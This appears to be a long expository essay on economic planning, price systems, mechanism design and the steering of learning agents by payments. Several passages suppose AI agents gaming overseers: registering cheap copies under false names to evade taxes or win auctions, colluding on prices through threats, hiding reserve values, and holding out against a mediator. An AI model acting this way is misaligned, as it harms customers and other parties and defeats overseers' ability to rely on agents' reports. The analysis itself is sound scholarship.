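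Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued in 1993 that computers had become powerful enough to plan an economy in full detail. They proposed using Leontief's equations, and their argument depended on the table A being mostly zeros. A door needs timber, hinges, glue and perhaps a few dozen other things, so every other entry in its column is zero. Suppose an economy has ten million products with 100 direct inputs each. One round of the calculation takes a billion multiplications. If 20 rounds are enough, the total is 20 billion, which a laptop can do within about a minute. Textbook elimination would take about 3 × 10²⁰ multiplications if it didn't skip the zeros.

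Shalizi considered linear programs, in which the planner also chooses among methods of production. The best bound he cites on the number of arithmetic steps grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. In 2012, a desktop computer with good software could solve a problem with 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. The economist Alec Nove put the number of distinct products in the Soviet Union in 1983 at 12 million. But the planner needs a separate variable for each product in each place, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With only a thousand places, there are 12 billion variables, and a single plan takes about a thousand years even on the one-second assumption.

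Settling for a rougher plan saves little computation, because the number of steps depends only weakly on precision. As far as Shalizi knew, calculating only the best prices, as Lange's board would, takes as long as calculating the best plan. Dividing the economy into independent problems would save an enormous amount of time, but shared resources such as labour connect all its parts. A planner could divide it anyway and use prices to make each part take account of the others. Shalizi observes that the parts would then look very much like firms in a market.

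Cockshott and Cottrell solve equations that allow no choice of production method, while Shalizi optimises over many methods, so their conclusions do not contradict each other. Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years also depends heavily on the assumption that solving time grows with the number of variables to the power of 3.5. If it grew with the cube, the same plan would take 32 years. With the square it would take 12 days, and in simple proportion 17 minutes. The power of 3.5 is an upper limit for the worst possible problem, and solvers usually do much better on problems with mostly empty tables, like those of an economy, so a thousand years is a poor forecast. The example does show that solving a problem with 12 million variables is weak evidence that anyone could solve one with 12 billion.

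### The new algorithm for linear programming

In November 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that answers one of the main open questions about linear programs. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that mathematicians could already solve every linear program in weakly polynomial time. The time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which includes the number of digits in the data. If a planner records the electricity used to make a door to ten decimal places instead of two, the computer may need more operations.

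A strongly polynomial algorithm has a limit on its arithmetic operations that depends only on the number of variables and constraints. In 2024, *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* gave one for linear programs with at most two non-zero entries in each row, or in each column, of the constraint matrix, and described the general case as still open. OpenAI's algorithm covers all linear programs.

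For a planner, finer measurements therefore no longer raise the limit on the number of operations, although each operation takes longer when the numbers have more digits. Shalizi's difficulty was instead with the number of variables. Polynomial growth can mean growth to the power 3.5 or to the power 20, so the new result does not by itself shorten the thousand years. The planner also still has to find out which inputs a door requires.

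Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, discusses a second result that OpenAI released the same day. The simplex method, an older way to solve linear programs, moves along the edges from one corner to the next, much as a planner might improve a plan one swap at a time. OpenAI proved that in some problems even the shortest such route is longer than any polynomial limit. Huiberts expects little practical effect, partly because working software differs from this simple description in many ways.

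### Fixed costs

In a linear program, the ten-thousandth door takes as much labour as the first. The calculation becomes only moderately harder if later doors take more labour, but it can become intractable if they take less. Shalizi's example is a regular flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which uses fuel and the crew's time however few passengers it carries. The planner has to choose between running the whole flight and not running it at all.

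The cement works that was too large for its market raises the same difficulty. A country with 30 possible sites for such works has 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of sites. In the worst case, known general methods are not drastically faster than checking every combination. Many real cases are easier, and grid operators solve a problem of this kind whenever they decide which power stations to start.

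Fixed costs are a problem for markets too. The cement works loses money if it sells at marginal cost, so a private owner would not build it without a subsidy. An owner who charges more may have a monopoly, because the market is too small for a second works. The theorem that a competitive market makes the best use of resources does not apply here, and neither does the planner's guarantee of a quick answer.

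### How few numbers a price system needs

*Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between where a society's information is and where the computing happens. In a sealed-bid auction, the bidders hold the information and the auctioneer does the computing, so the bidders have to send in their bids however fast the auctioneer's computer is.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz turned Hayek's claim about prices into a mathematical question in 1960. He asked how much people have to communicate to reach an efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. In the simplest version, somebody posts a proposal on a noticeboard. Each trader compares it with her own private tastes and costs, and replies only whether she accepts her part. The amount of communication is the number of figures in the proposal.

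Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter developed the general theory in 1974. For a competitive market with N traders and L goods, the proposal needs N(L − 1) numbers. With 100 traders and 11 goods, that means 10 relative prices and 990 trades, or 1,000 numbers in total. Under the theory's conditions, no other system that always reaches an efficient outcome can use fewer. If each trader instead had to report her ranking of every possible combination of goods, there would be no limit to how many numbers she might need.

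Those conditions exclude fixed costs like the ones at the cement works. They also exclude tricks such as packing two numbers into one by alternating their digits. The theorem counts only the figures in the proposal that everyone finally accepts, not those in any earlier failed proposals.

The result is a reason to prefer prices to detailed reports, but it has no bearing on who should own the factories, because Lange's board could post the same prices as a private market.

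### When every bundle needs a price

Coordinating a plan through prices takes much more communication when goods are indivisible and their values depend on one another. Suppose a city sells two delivery slots, one on Monday and one on Tuesday. One haulier would pay £100 for both but nothing for one alone. A rival needs only one and would pay £60 for either. The best result is for the first haulier to get both slots, because the pair is worth most to it. But to stop the rival from buying, the city must charge at least £60 for each slot, and the pair then costs at least £120, more than the first haulier will pay. Separate prices for Monday and Tuesday therefore can't produce the best result, and the city needs a third price for the pair, such as £80 when a single slot costs £65.

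Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in 2006 that people cannot avoid this by communicating in some other way. However they communicate, if they have found the most valuable allocation and can be sure of it, their messages contain enough information to work out prices that support it. They can be sure only if they have ruled out every better allocation. If the messages don't limit what the rival might pay for some bundle, that bundle could be worth more to him than everything in the proposed plan.

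In general, the supporting prices must cover every bundle and may have to differ between buyers. Thirty slots can form 2³⁰ − 1 bundles, or 1,073,741,823. Even if the city accepts less than the full possible gains, the hauliers may still need a number of messages that grows exponentially with the number of slots to guarantee a larger share than selling all 30 as a single lot would bring.

This is the worst case over all the values hauliers might have. If each slot were worth the same to a haulier whatever else it won, 30 numbers would describe its values. Real hauliers are probably somewhere in between, with a few combinations that matter to them and many they would never consider.

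Faster computers cannot reduce the number of messages, but AI agents might get around part of the problem. A haulier's agent works out each of its billion values from its weights, its instructions and the day's schedule, so the haulier could send the city a copy of all three, and the city's computer could use the copy to value any bundle. This does not contradict the theorem, because most of the patterns of value it covers have no such compact description. The city would still have to search for the best division, which is intractable in the worst case, and the haulier would have to reveal the information its agent conceals when it bargains.

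### Limits on markets

Hamilton and colleagues mention a long tradition in economics of arguing that markets reach efficient outcomes no central authority could compute. Theorems about how prices adjust only partly support this claim.

Many economists have described markets as finding their prices by trial and error, much as Lange's board would. In 1960 Herbert Scarf showed that this search can go on forever without reaching prices that balance the market. His example has three people and three goods, say apples, bread and cheese. Each person owns a basket of one good and wants two goods in equal amounts. The first owns apples and wants apples and bread, the second owns bread and wants bread and cheese, and the third owns cheese and wants cheese and apples. The market balances when all three prices are equal.

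Suppose a basket of apples starts at £2 and a basket of bread or cheese at £1. The owner of the apples can afford two-thirds of a basket each of apples and bread. The owner of the bread can afford half a basket each of bread and cheese, and the owner of the cheese a third of a basket each of cheese and apples. Total demand is exactly one basket of apples, seven-sixths of a basket of bread and five-sixths of a basket of cheese. The board therefore raises the price of bread, cuts the price of cheese and leaves the price of apples unchanged, although that is the one out of line. Apples become cheaper later, but by then bread is too expensive.

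If each price changes smoothly at a rate equal to the shortage of that good, the sum of the squares of the prices and the product of the prices both stay constant. For a given sum of squares, the product is largest when the prices are equal. Prices that start out unequal therefore cycle and never reach the balance.

The cycle arises because each person wants goods in fixed proportions. Steel and aluminium, by contrast, are substitutes, so a higher price for one increases demand for the other. Kenneth Arrow, Henry Block and Hurwicz proved in 1959 that the adjustment settles down when all goods are substitutes in this sense. Lange's scheme works in such an economy, provided the board can repeat its rounds faster than conditions change.

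A better procedure could find the balancing prices in Scarf's example at once. But in 2006, Bruno Codenotti and colleagues showed that when people want goods in fixed proportions, finding such prices can be as hard as finding an equilibrium of a two-player game. An equilibrium always exists in such a game, but the standard methods can take exponentially long to find one, and most computer scientists have long doubted that any method is fast in every case. If they are right, traders can't always find balancing prices quickly either, because a computer could imitate them. Fast methods exist for some simpler economies, including those in which people treat goods as perfect substitutes.

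Real traders mostly strike deals in pairs, as the joinery and the haulier did, rather than try to find prices that would balance every market at once. Shalizi describes Robert Axtell's finding that trade in pairs approaches an equilibrium in a time that grows only with the square of the size of the problem, which is much faster than any central method Shalizi knew of. The drawback is that the outcome depends on who trades with whom and in what order, so two firms that start out alike may end up with different amounts.

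AI agents that bargain in pairs would presumably have the same drawback. That drawback also lets an overseer steer, because a platform that decides which agents meet first can change the outcome without setting prices.

### Is planning undecidable?

Some arguments go further and claim that no computer, however fast, could plan an economy. *Computability and economic planning* uses a theorem of Georg Cantor about infinite sets to argue that a central planner would need an uncountable set of prices, too many to number even with endless time. This argument requires infinitely many goods, but any catalogue that people could write down is finite, and markets have no prices for goods that nobody has thought of.

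A more careful result, from June 2026, draws on Austrian economics. It starts from a formal version of Mises's theory of action, with axioms about people, their aims, the means available to them and the order of events. Proof-checking software has confirmed that the axioms are consistent. The further claim is that once the theory includes production, it contains an economy that imitates any given computer program. If a planner had a procedure for telling whether any given economy could reach a chosen target, the planner could therefore also tell whether any given program would eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the planner's general question is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly in every case.

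The economies in the theorem cannot have a last date, because showing that a program never stops means following it through unlimited time. A planner with a five-year horizon and a finite list of possible actions could in principle check every combination, though this might take longer than the age of the universe. The theorem's planner must also give an answer for every conceivable economy, while a real planner has only one. Similarly, programmers have no general test for whether a program will stop, yet they often prove that a particular program will. The result also depends on a theory of production that its proponents leave to later research, and the software has checked only the axioms and some basic consequences.

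Even if the proof is complete, it does not favour markets, because the limit applies to anyone trying to predict the economy. Traders in an economy that imitates an arbitrary program would be no more able than a planner to determine whether it would reach the target.

The same work claims to recover Mises's argument about prices as a theorem. In a language that describes only each person's own ranking of aims, no formula can define which allocation is best for society. Adding prices makes such a formula possible, but so does adding the planner's values of 3 and 4 for doors and windows. Mises's argument therefore still needs a reason why such values could come only from a market.

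### How much an overseer has to compute

The city that charges lorries has a much smaller problem than a planner. It announces one charge and measures the pollution. Suppose pollution always falls as the charge rises, and the city wants the lowest whole-pound charge between £0 and £100 that meets its target. It can try £50, then £25 or £75 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Seven trials are enough. At three months each, they would take nearly two years, most of it spent waiting for traffic to respond.

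Neighbouring cities complicate this, because each city's charge sends lorries to the others. Ten cities with 101 possible charges each have about 10²⁰ combinations, too many to try. The cities can avoid this search if each starts with no charge and raises it in small steps only while its own air is too dirty. The charges then only go up, and they stop at roughly the lowest set that satisfies every city, if there is one.

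The prices in Scarf's example cycle because raising one can create a surplus elsewhere, which lowers another price. Here, a higher charge in one city can give the other cities a reason to raise theirs, but never a reason to lower them. The cities also get the information they need from their own instruments, so a haulier's agent cannot mislead them with a false report.

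## Theorems about incentives and payments

A city that can measure its own air still has to ask hauliers what a detour would cost them, because only they know. The answer a haulier's agent gives depends on what it expects the city to do with it. Economists developed a mathematical theory of this problem from the calculation debate. Its theorems show limits on what planners, markets and overseers can achieve when agents have private information and interests of their own. More recent theorems concern software that learns by repetition, and how cheaply payments can move it from one pattern of behaviour to another.

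### From Hayek to mechanism design

In his Nobel Prize lecture, Roger Myerson says Hurwicz led the mathematical economists who took up Hayek's challenge to study communication. Hurwicz's question about how few numbers a price system needs was part of a wider framework, which the Nobel Prize's *Speed read* traces to the arguments between Lange and Hayek. The framework treats economic institutions as mechanisms, which are sets of rules that turn what agents report or do into an outcome and payments. The reports are bids in an auction and orders for steel on Lange's board, where the rules set the next price.

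Theorists at first left incentives aside. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits the theory's later range of uses to Hurwicz's 1972 question of whether agents have any reason to follow the rules. Under Lange's scheme, a manager who buys half the country's steel could order less than she needs, wait for the board to cut the price, and then order the full amount. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if agents do best by reporting honestly and following the rules.

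Hurwicz proved that when there are only a few traders, no mechanism they join voluntarily can always be efficient and always make honesty each trader's best policy. VoxEU describes his analysis as exposing a major weakness of socialism, its lack of proper individual incentives, but a large private buyer can hold back orders too.

The field's main tool is the revelation principle. An equilibrium of a mechanism is a pattern of behaviour in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone. Under the revelation principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is another mechanism in which agents simply report their private information, and honest reporting is an equilibrium that produces the same outcomes.

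An example from *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) shows how the proof works. A bidder values an item at $100 but bids $70 because she thinks $70 will win. The auctioneer can offer her software that takes her true value and then bids $70 for her. She has no reason to enter a false value, because the software already makes the bid she would have chosen.

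Theorists who want to show that no mechanism can reach some goal therefore need to check only those in which participants report honestly. But the principle is a poor guide to practice, because the software has to know how bidders would have behaved, and the bidder has to trust that nobody will use the $100 against her later. Her full report might also contain billions of numbers, as with the thirty delivery slots.

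### A tax that rewards honesty

Suppose three hauliers, Abbott, Brook and Carr, have to decide whether to build a shared loading yard. After paying an equal share of the cost, Abbott would gain £5,000 a year and Brook £3,000, while Carr would lose £6,000. The yard is worth building because it would leave the three with a combined net gain of £2,000 a year.

If the city asks for these figures and adds them up, everyone will exaggerate. Oettler's *Clarke Tax* describes the same problem among students who split the cost of a €600 television. Those who want it name a very high figure, and the others name a very low one.

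The economist Edward Clarke published a remedy in 1971. The city adds up the reports and builds the yard if the total is positive. It then works out, for each agent, what the decision would have been without that agent's report. If the report changed the decision, the agent pays a tax equal to the others' net loss from the change.

| Agent | Value of "yes" | Total for the other two | Decision without this agent | Tax | Result after tax |
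|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | +5 | −3 | no | 3 | +2 |
| Brook | +3 | −1 | no | 1 | +2 |
| Carr | −6 | +8 | yes | 0 | −6 |

Carr could stop the yard by reporting −9, which would bring the total to −1. But its report would change the decision and leave the other two worse off by 8 in total, so Carr would pay 8 to avoid a loss of 6. It would end up 2 worse off than if it had reported honestly.

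The tax works because its size depends only on what the other agents report. An agent's own report determines only whether it changes the decision. The agent gains from changing the decision only when its stake is larger than the others' combined net stake, which is also when the decision ought to change. This holds even if the other agents are dishonest.

The same idea works for auctions of several items, where each winner pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the other bidders. Economists call this the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism.

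### One agent posing as two

Now suppose Carr registers two agents under different names, and each reports −9. The total is −10, so the city drops the yard. If the city leaves out either one of Carr's agents, the total is still negative, at −1, so neither agent changes the decision alone and neither pays anything. Carr avoids a loss of 6 without paying, and the group as a whole loses a project worth 2.

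Abbott can do the same. If it had two agents reporting +50 each, Abbott would get the yard without paying tax, and the decision would go to whoever exaggerated most. Two separate firms can also avoid the tax if they trust each other. If Abbott and Brook each report +10, the yard goes ahead and neither owes tax.

In an auction, a bidder can use false names to win goods at a discount. Suppose one haulier would pay £100 for a pair of delivery slots and a rival would pay only £80 for the pair, so the rival should lose. If the rival instead bids £80 for Monday under one name and £80 for Tuesday under another, the two bids total £160 and beat the £100 bid. For each slot, the rival pays only the £20 by which the £100 bid exceeds its bid for the other slot, so it gets both for £40.

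Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) proved that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism is vulnerable to bids made under false names, and that no auction of several items can be both immune to such bids and always efficient. They were considering people with several email addresses. A firm that invented a second haulier used to need someone to handle its correspondence, but it can now start a second copy of its AI agent for pennies and have the copy negotiate as that haulier.

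*VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) notes that auctions designed to resist false names produce little total value, and suggests that it may sometimes be better to keep the ordinary mechanism and tolerate some cheating. The problem is worse in voting. Conitzer showed in 2008 that when voters can freely create extra identities, the best rule that is immune to false names and treats two options alike follows the voters if they are unanimous and otherwise tosses a coin.

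The prospects are much better if each extra identity costs something. Wagman (2009), in joint work with Conitzer, designed a voting rule for that case that almost always picks the majority's choice in a large electorate. An overseer of AI agents would therefore have to charge for each registration or tie every agent to a known firm before relying on the agents' reports.

### Money that cannot go back

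Abbott and Brook paid £4,000 in tax, and the city cannot simply return it. If it promised each of the three hauliers a third, Carr would get £1,333 by reporting honestly. By reporting a loss of £7,900 instead, Carr could raise the other two firms' taxes to £7,800 without stopping the yard, and its share would rise to £2,600. The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. No scheme can always make honesty each agent's best policy, always choose the most valuable decision and always keep all the money among the agents.

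The city can safely return part of it by basing each agent's refund only on what the others reported. False names complicate this too, because an agent can use a second name to collect a second refund. In *False-name-proof redistribution mechanism*, Sakurai, Conitzer and colleagues (2009) designed what they describe as the first refund scheme that does not reward agents for using false names.

A similar shortage of money arises in the simplest trade. The joinery in Leeds was willing to pay up to £300 to move its doors, and the haulier's cost was £90. To get both to report these figures honestly, Clarke's method would charge the joinery £90 and pay the haulier £300, and somebody else would have to provide the missing £210.

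Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can bring about every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller if both are free to walk away and no outsider adds money. The result applies when each knows only their own value or cost and neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile.

In a standard example, the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from £0 to £400. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be about £67. The best possible mechanism achieves about £56, because it allows trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least £100. AI agents can make offers faster and more cheaply than people, but each side still has a reason to hide the worst price it would accept.

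The theorem does not apply if everyone knows that the job is worth at least £200 and costs at most £150, because both sides would accept any fixed price in between. The loss also shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers compete.

The result also depends on both sides being free to refuse. If a single owner could order the haulier to carry the doors whenever the reports justified it, a scheme published in 1979 by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet would bring about every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, provided each side expected the other to be honest. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, suggests that models of hidden information may show the advantages of socialism, while models of hidden effort show its disadvantages. A manager who bears none of the losses has less reason to look after the lorries, and giving her a stake large enough to change that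 makes her almost an owner.

### Rewards that a designer can set

A developer who writes the agents' objectives does not have to coax honest reports out of them. The remaining difficulty is to choose objectives that add up to a good result. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, working at NASA around 2000, proposed what researchers now call difference rewards. If G measures how well the whole system does, agent i receives

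Dᵢ = G(with agent i's action) − G(without agent i).

Suppose ten lorries can each drive through a city or take a bypass. The bypass takes 12 minutes. The city route takes as many minutes as there are lorries on it. If each agent minimises its own journey time, all ten drive through the city and spend 100 minutes in total. With difference rewards, each agent minimises the time it adds to the total. The sixth lorry in the city adds 11 minutes, 6 for itself and 1 for each of the other five, so it still drives through the city. A seventh would add 13, so it takes the bypass. The total falls to 84 minutes, which is the lowest possible.

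A charge equal to the delay each lorry causes the others would have the same effect, and Clarke's tax likewise makes an agent pay for the loss it causes. The term that Wolpert and Tumer subtract does not depend on what the agent does, so an agent can raise its reward only by raising G. Subtracting this term also removes much of the noise from the reward. If every agent received G itself, one among thousands could hardly tell whether its choice had helped.

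The designer must be able to work out how the system would have performed without each agent. In an economy with many owners, the designer would also need the owners' consent, and a firm whose lorry takes the 12-minute bypass has a reason to switch to an agent that serves the firm's own interests.

Difference rewards can also leave agents stuck in a poor arrangement. In the game called a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Suppose Abbott and Brook can likewise pool their loads or work alone, with payoffs taken from *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026). If both pool, each gets 1. If both work alone, each gets 0.6. If only one tries to pool, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.7.

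Both arrangements are equilibria. If both firms are working alone and only one switches to pooling, the total falls from 1.2 to 0.7, so even an agent that cares only about the total will keep working alone. A selfish agent will pool only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to pool.

### Steering agents that learn

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) ask how an outsider could move such agents to the better equilibrium at low cost. They require each agent to be a no-regret learner, but assume little else about how it thinks. Over many rounds, a no-regret learner does on average about as well as the best single strategy it could have kept to. Its regret is the total by which it falls short of that strategy. With standard learning methods, regret grows roughly like the square root of the number of rounds, T, so after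 10,000 rounds it might be 100, or 0.01 a round.

The outsider, called the mediator, watches agents play the same game repeatedly, with payoffs between 0 and 1. In each round it can promise payments that depend on what the agents do, but it cannot fine them. It wants play to settle at a target equilibrium while its average payment per round falls towards zero. Without some limit on payments the problem would be trivial, because the mediator could buy any behaviour.

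In games where each agent makes a single choice at the same time as the others, the mediator makes two promises:

- An agent that plays its part in the target always receives a small bonus, α.
- If it plays its part and somebody else does not, it also receives 1, the most it could have lost.

With a bonus of 0.1, Abbott now gets 1.1 from pooling whatever Brook does. Working alone would give Abbott only 0.7 if Brook pools and 0.6 if Brook works alone, so pooling is always better, and the same is true for Brook. The mediator has in effect insured each firm against the other working alone. Once both firms have learned that pooling is better, neither needs compensation any more, and the mediator pays only the bonus.

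The mediator's cost depends on the size of the bonus, α. An agent gives up at least α each time it departs from the target, so if its regret over T rounds is at most R, it can depart about R/α times. The mediator's average payment per round is roughly α for the bonus plus R/(αT) for compensation. A smaller bonus reduces the first term but increases the second, because the agents take longer to learn. When R is √T, a bonus of about T^(−1/4) minimizes the average payment, which then shrinks at the same rate.

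Ignoring constants, 10,000 rounds require payments of about 0.1 per round for each agent, or 1,000 per agent in total. As the number of rounds grows, the average payment falls but the total rises, so a million rounds require about 0.03 per round, or 32,000 per agent. Pooling gains each firm 0.4 per round, or 4,000 over 10,000 rounds, so the payments look well worth making.

The constants matter, however. For two agents whose regret is √T, the bound that Zhang and colleagues prove is 0.57 a round after 10,000 rounds, which is more than the gain from pooling. It falls to 0.1 only after about ten million rounds. They did not try to tighten this upper limit on the cost, so it is a poor forecast of the actual cost.

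### Why a fixed budget fails

A mediator with a fixed total budget cannot give such a guarantee, however large the budget. The proof uses agents that learn well but are stubborn. Two agents have settled on the worse of two equilibria, where neither has any regret. The mediator can move them only with an offer that makes another choice attractive. The agents then respond in a way that costs the mediator more than half a unit, and return to their old behaviour as soon as the offer lapses.

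A mediator with a budget of B can afford this at most 2B times. The proof allows the agents a regret of up to 2√T, and the regret they accumulate in those rounds stays within that limit if they begin late enough. In total, they can play the worse equilibrium in all but 2B + B² rounds. With a budget of 100, the exceptions come to 10,200 rounds, however long the game lasts.

Most real learners would probably be easier to steer. Once Abbott and Brook are both pooling, neither has any reason to stop, so one push might be enough. But the mediator knows only that their regret is small, which is also true of the stubborn agents.

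### When the mediator sees only what happened

Many interactions involve several moves, and the mediator may see what the agents did but not what they would have done in other circumstances. If each payment also has a fixed cap, steering can be impossible.

The counterexample is a stag hunt with n players. With 100 hauliers, for example, each can either keep a lorry free for a convoy or take a private job. On most days only one haulier chooses, and it gets half a unit for taking the private job and nothing for keeping the lorry free. On one day in 101, all of them choose in turn. If they all keep their lorries free, the convoy runs and each gets 1, but if anyone takes a private job, the day ends and nobody gets anything. No haulier can tell which kind of day it is. They do best if they all keep their lorries free, but if the others all take private jobs, each does better by taking them too.

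The mediator would like to insure a haulier that keeps its lorry free while the others do not. But when that haulier is the only one choosing, the mediator cannot see what the others would have done. If it pays for such days, it must keep paying after everyone has switched. The mediator can tell that the others have let a haulier down only on a convoy day when that haulier chooses first and the next one takes a private job. That happens about once in 10,000 days, so the payment would have to be about 50 times the largest payoff in the game to be worthwhile for the haulier. It would have to be larger still with more hauliers, so no fixed cap on the payment is enough for every game.

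The mediator can succeed if the cap grows with the number of rounds T, roughly like T^(1/8). It pays a small bonus when everyone follows the target. When someone doesn't, it pays a large sum to those who did. The average payment then shrinks only like T^(−1/8), which is about 0.32 after 10,000 rounds. In most of Zhang and colleagues' test games, which used one common learning method, a small fixed cap was enough to bring the agents exactly to the target.

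AI agents could make this problem easier, because an overseer could test copies of the hauliers' agents to find out what each would have done on the days when nobody asked it. If the overseer can see the agents' full strategies, a fixed cap is enough again and the rate returns to T^(−1/4).

### Why payments may need advice

Sometimes the mediator wants agents to be unpredictable to each other. Suppose two agents each choose A or B. Each gains 1 if their choices match and loses 1 if they differ, but a match harms a customer. In the equilibrium that is best for the customer, each agent chooses at random. But both choosing A and both choosing B are also equilibria, so a mediator using only payments would have to keep paying substantial sums to stop the agents from settling on one of them.

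The mediator can solve this by giving advice. It tosses a coin for each agent and privately recommends A or B. An agent told to choose A knows that the other is equally likely to have heard A or B, so it cannot gain by ignoring the advice. Following the recommendation is now a definite strategy, and the mediator can reward it with the same bonus and compensation as before. The mediator can steer agents to any pattern of recommendations that no agent gains by disobeying. By a version of the revelation principle, these patterns include every equilibrium that any other form of advice could produce.

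### Whether AI agents fit the assumption

Language models are not guaranteed to have low regret. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, found that models of the time often behaved like no-regret learners and reached equilibria in repeated games, but that GPT-4 failed in some simple cases. How an operator presents past play also affects agents' behavior. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing* (2025) compared agents that saw only their own earlier actions with agents that also saw others' actions, and agents told their payoffs with agents told their regret.

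Developers could train models directly for low regret. Park and colleagues proposed a training objective that penalises regret, and *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the idea to a stricter kind of regret. The paper's proofs cover only very small models.

More capable agents may violate the assumption for a different reason. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that, under stated conditions, agents that infer each other's strategies and plan ahead will eventually play close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. Threats can sustain such an equilibrium; for example, two hauliers' agents might keep prices high because each expects a price war if it undercuts the other. Measured round by round, each would have earned more by undercutting, so its regret grows steadily and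 the steering theorems no longer apply.

An agent that plans ahead may also notice that the mediator pays to change its behaviour, and hold out for more. A no-regret learner cannot do this for long, because it would give up too much payoff. By assuming no-regret learners, the theorems leave out part of the problem that Hurwicz raised. They also assume a fixed number of agents, so they don't cover a firm that could register ten copies of its agent and collect ten bonuses.

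### What the mediator has to know

To set the bonus, the mediator needs a bound on regret. Suppose it expects regret of at most 100 over 10,000 rounds and offers a bonus of 0.1. Each agent can then depart from the target in at most about a tenth of the rounds. If regret is actually 1,000, the same calculation allows departures in every round, so the bonus guarantees nothing.

It also needs a target that is an equilibrium, which rules out many of the goals an overseer might have. Abbott and Brook will go on pooling because it suits them both. Clean air is not an equilibrium, because each haulier gains by driving through the city even if all the others stay out. If that gain is 0.2 a round, the mediator has to pay more than 0.2 a round for as long as it wants clean air, or impose a lasting charge.

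Whether a target is an equilibrium depends on what each agent would gain from each alternative. Zhang and colleagues assume that the mediator knows the whole game, including these payoffs. The mediator can then compute the best equilibrium either beforehand or while steering, though the average payment shrinks more slowly, like T^(−1/6), if it does so while steering. In both cases, the mediator starts with knowledge that Hayek said no central authority could have.

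Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) answer this objection in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, which shows that a mediator can discover the agents' payoffs through the payments themselves. The mediator pays a little less for whatever an agent has just chosen and a little more for what it passed over. If the agent values the motorway 0.3 above the city road, it stops favouring either when the city road pays 0.3 more, so the difference in payments reveals its preference. The agent does not have to describe its preferences or even know them at the start. This is Lange's trial and error, used to find the agents' values instead of the price of steel. The paper also allows for lasting payments where the result is worth more to the mediator than the payments cost.

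With several agents, the mediator studies one at a time, paying the others to keep to one combination of choices, then to the next. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, no method is much faster. Thirty agents with two options each have about a billion combinations, and each agent may value every combination differently. The mediator sees only thirty yes-or-no choices a round, so it needs at least about a billion rounds, which would take 34 years at one round a second. With forty agents, it would take about 35,000 years.

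The bound covers games in which each agent's choice can affect every other agent differently. If a haulier cares only about its own route and how many others take it, sixty numbers describe its payoffs in the game with thirty agents. An overseer could learn such a game quickly, but only if it knew beforehand that the game had this form.

Yorulmaz and Başar combine learning and steering in games with several moves, where the mediator sees only the moves agents actually make. To test how much an agent dislikes an option, the mediator offers a fixed payment for it over many rounds and counts how often the agent takes the option. The payment was roughly enough if the agent takes the option at least three-quarters of the time, and too small if it does so at most a quarter of the time. The mediator repeats the test with adjusted payments to narrow down how much the agent needs to be paid. It uses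 about 1,000 of the first 10,000 rounds for these tests and steers with its best estimates in the rest.

The table shows how the average payment to each agent falls in these theorems when regret grows like √T. The last column again ignores constants.

| What the mediator knows and sees | Cap on each payment | Average payment | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and target known, full strategies seen | fixed | T^(−1/4) | 0.10 |
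| Payoffs known, target computed while steering, full strategies seen | fixed | T^(−1/6) | 0.22 |
| Payoffs and target known, only realised play seen | grows like T^(1/8) | T^(−1/8) | 0.32 |
| Payoffs unknown, only realised play seen | grows like T^(1/8) | T^(−1/8) | 0.32 |

In Yorulmaz and Başar's simulated stag hunt, the agents learned to follow recommendations almost at once, while the mediator took much longer to learn what to recommend. They note that this game is easy because the mediator's preferred outcome is already an equilibrium. The mediator must still know which moves are possible, and each agent must treat every test as a separate situation. The second requirement may hold for AI agents, since an operator can start a fresh session for each test, but not if the agents keep notes between sessions.

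All of these theorems take the mediator's objective as given, and they hold equally well when that objective is bad. A platform that earned more when hauliers overcharged their customers could use the same payments and private recommendations to get them to overcharge, provided that overcharging was an equilibrium.

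## Whose goals an economy serves

An overseer has to choose a goal, whatever method of steering it uses. Leaving buyers and sellers to get what they want in a competitive market does not avoid the choice. When people's wants conflict, the market reaches the same outcome as a planner who gives some people's wants more weight than others', and economists have worked out those weights.

### The weights in a market

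In a competitive equilibrium, everyone treats prices as given and supply matches demand. Under the first welfare theorem, this outcome is efficient, meaning nobody can gain unless someone else loses.

To prove this, suppose another outcome would make one household better off and none worse off. The household that gains could not have afforded its new goods at the market's prices, or it would have bought them already. The other households' new goods must cost at least as much as what they have now. All the new goods together would therefore cost more than everything the economy now supplies. But firms already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the economy could not supply the new goods.

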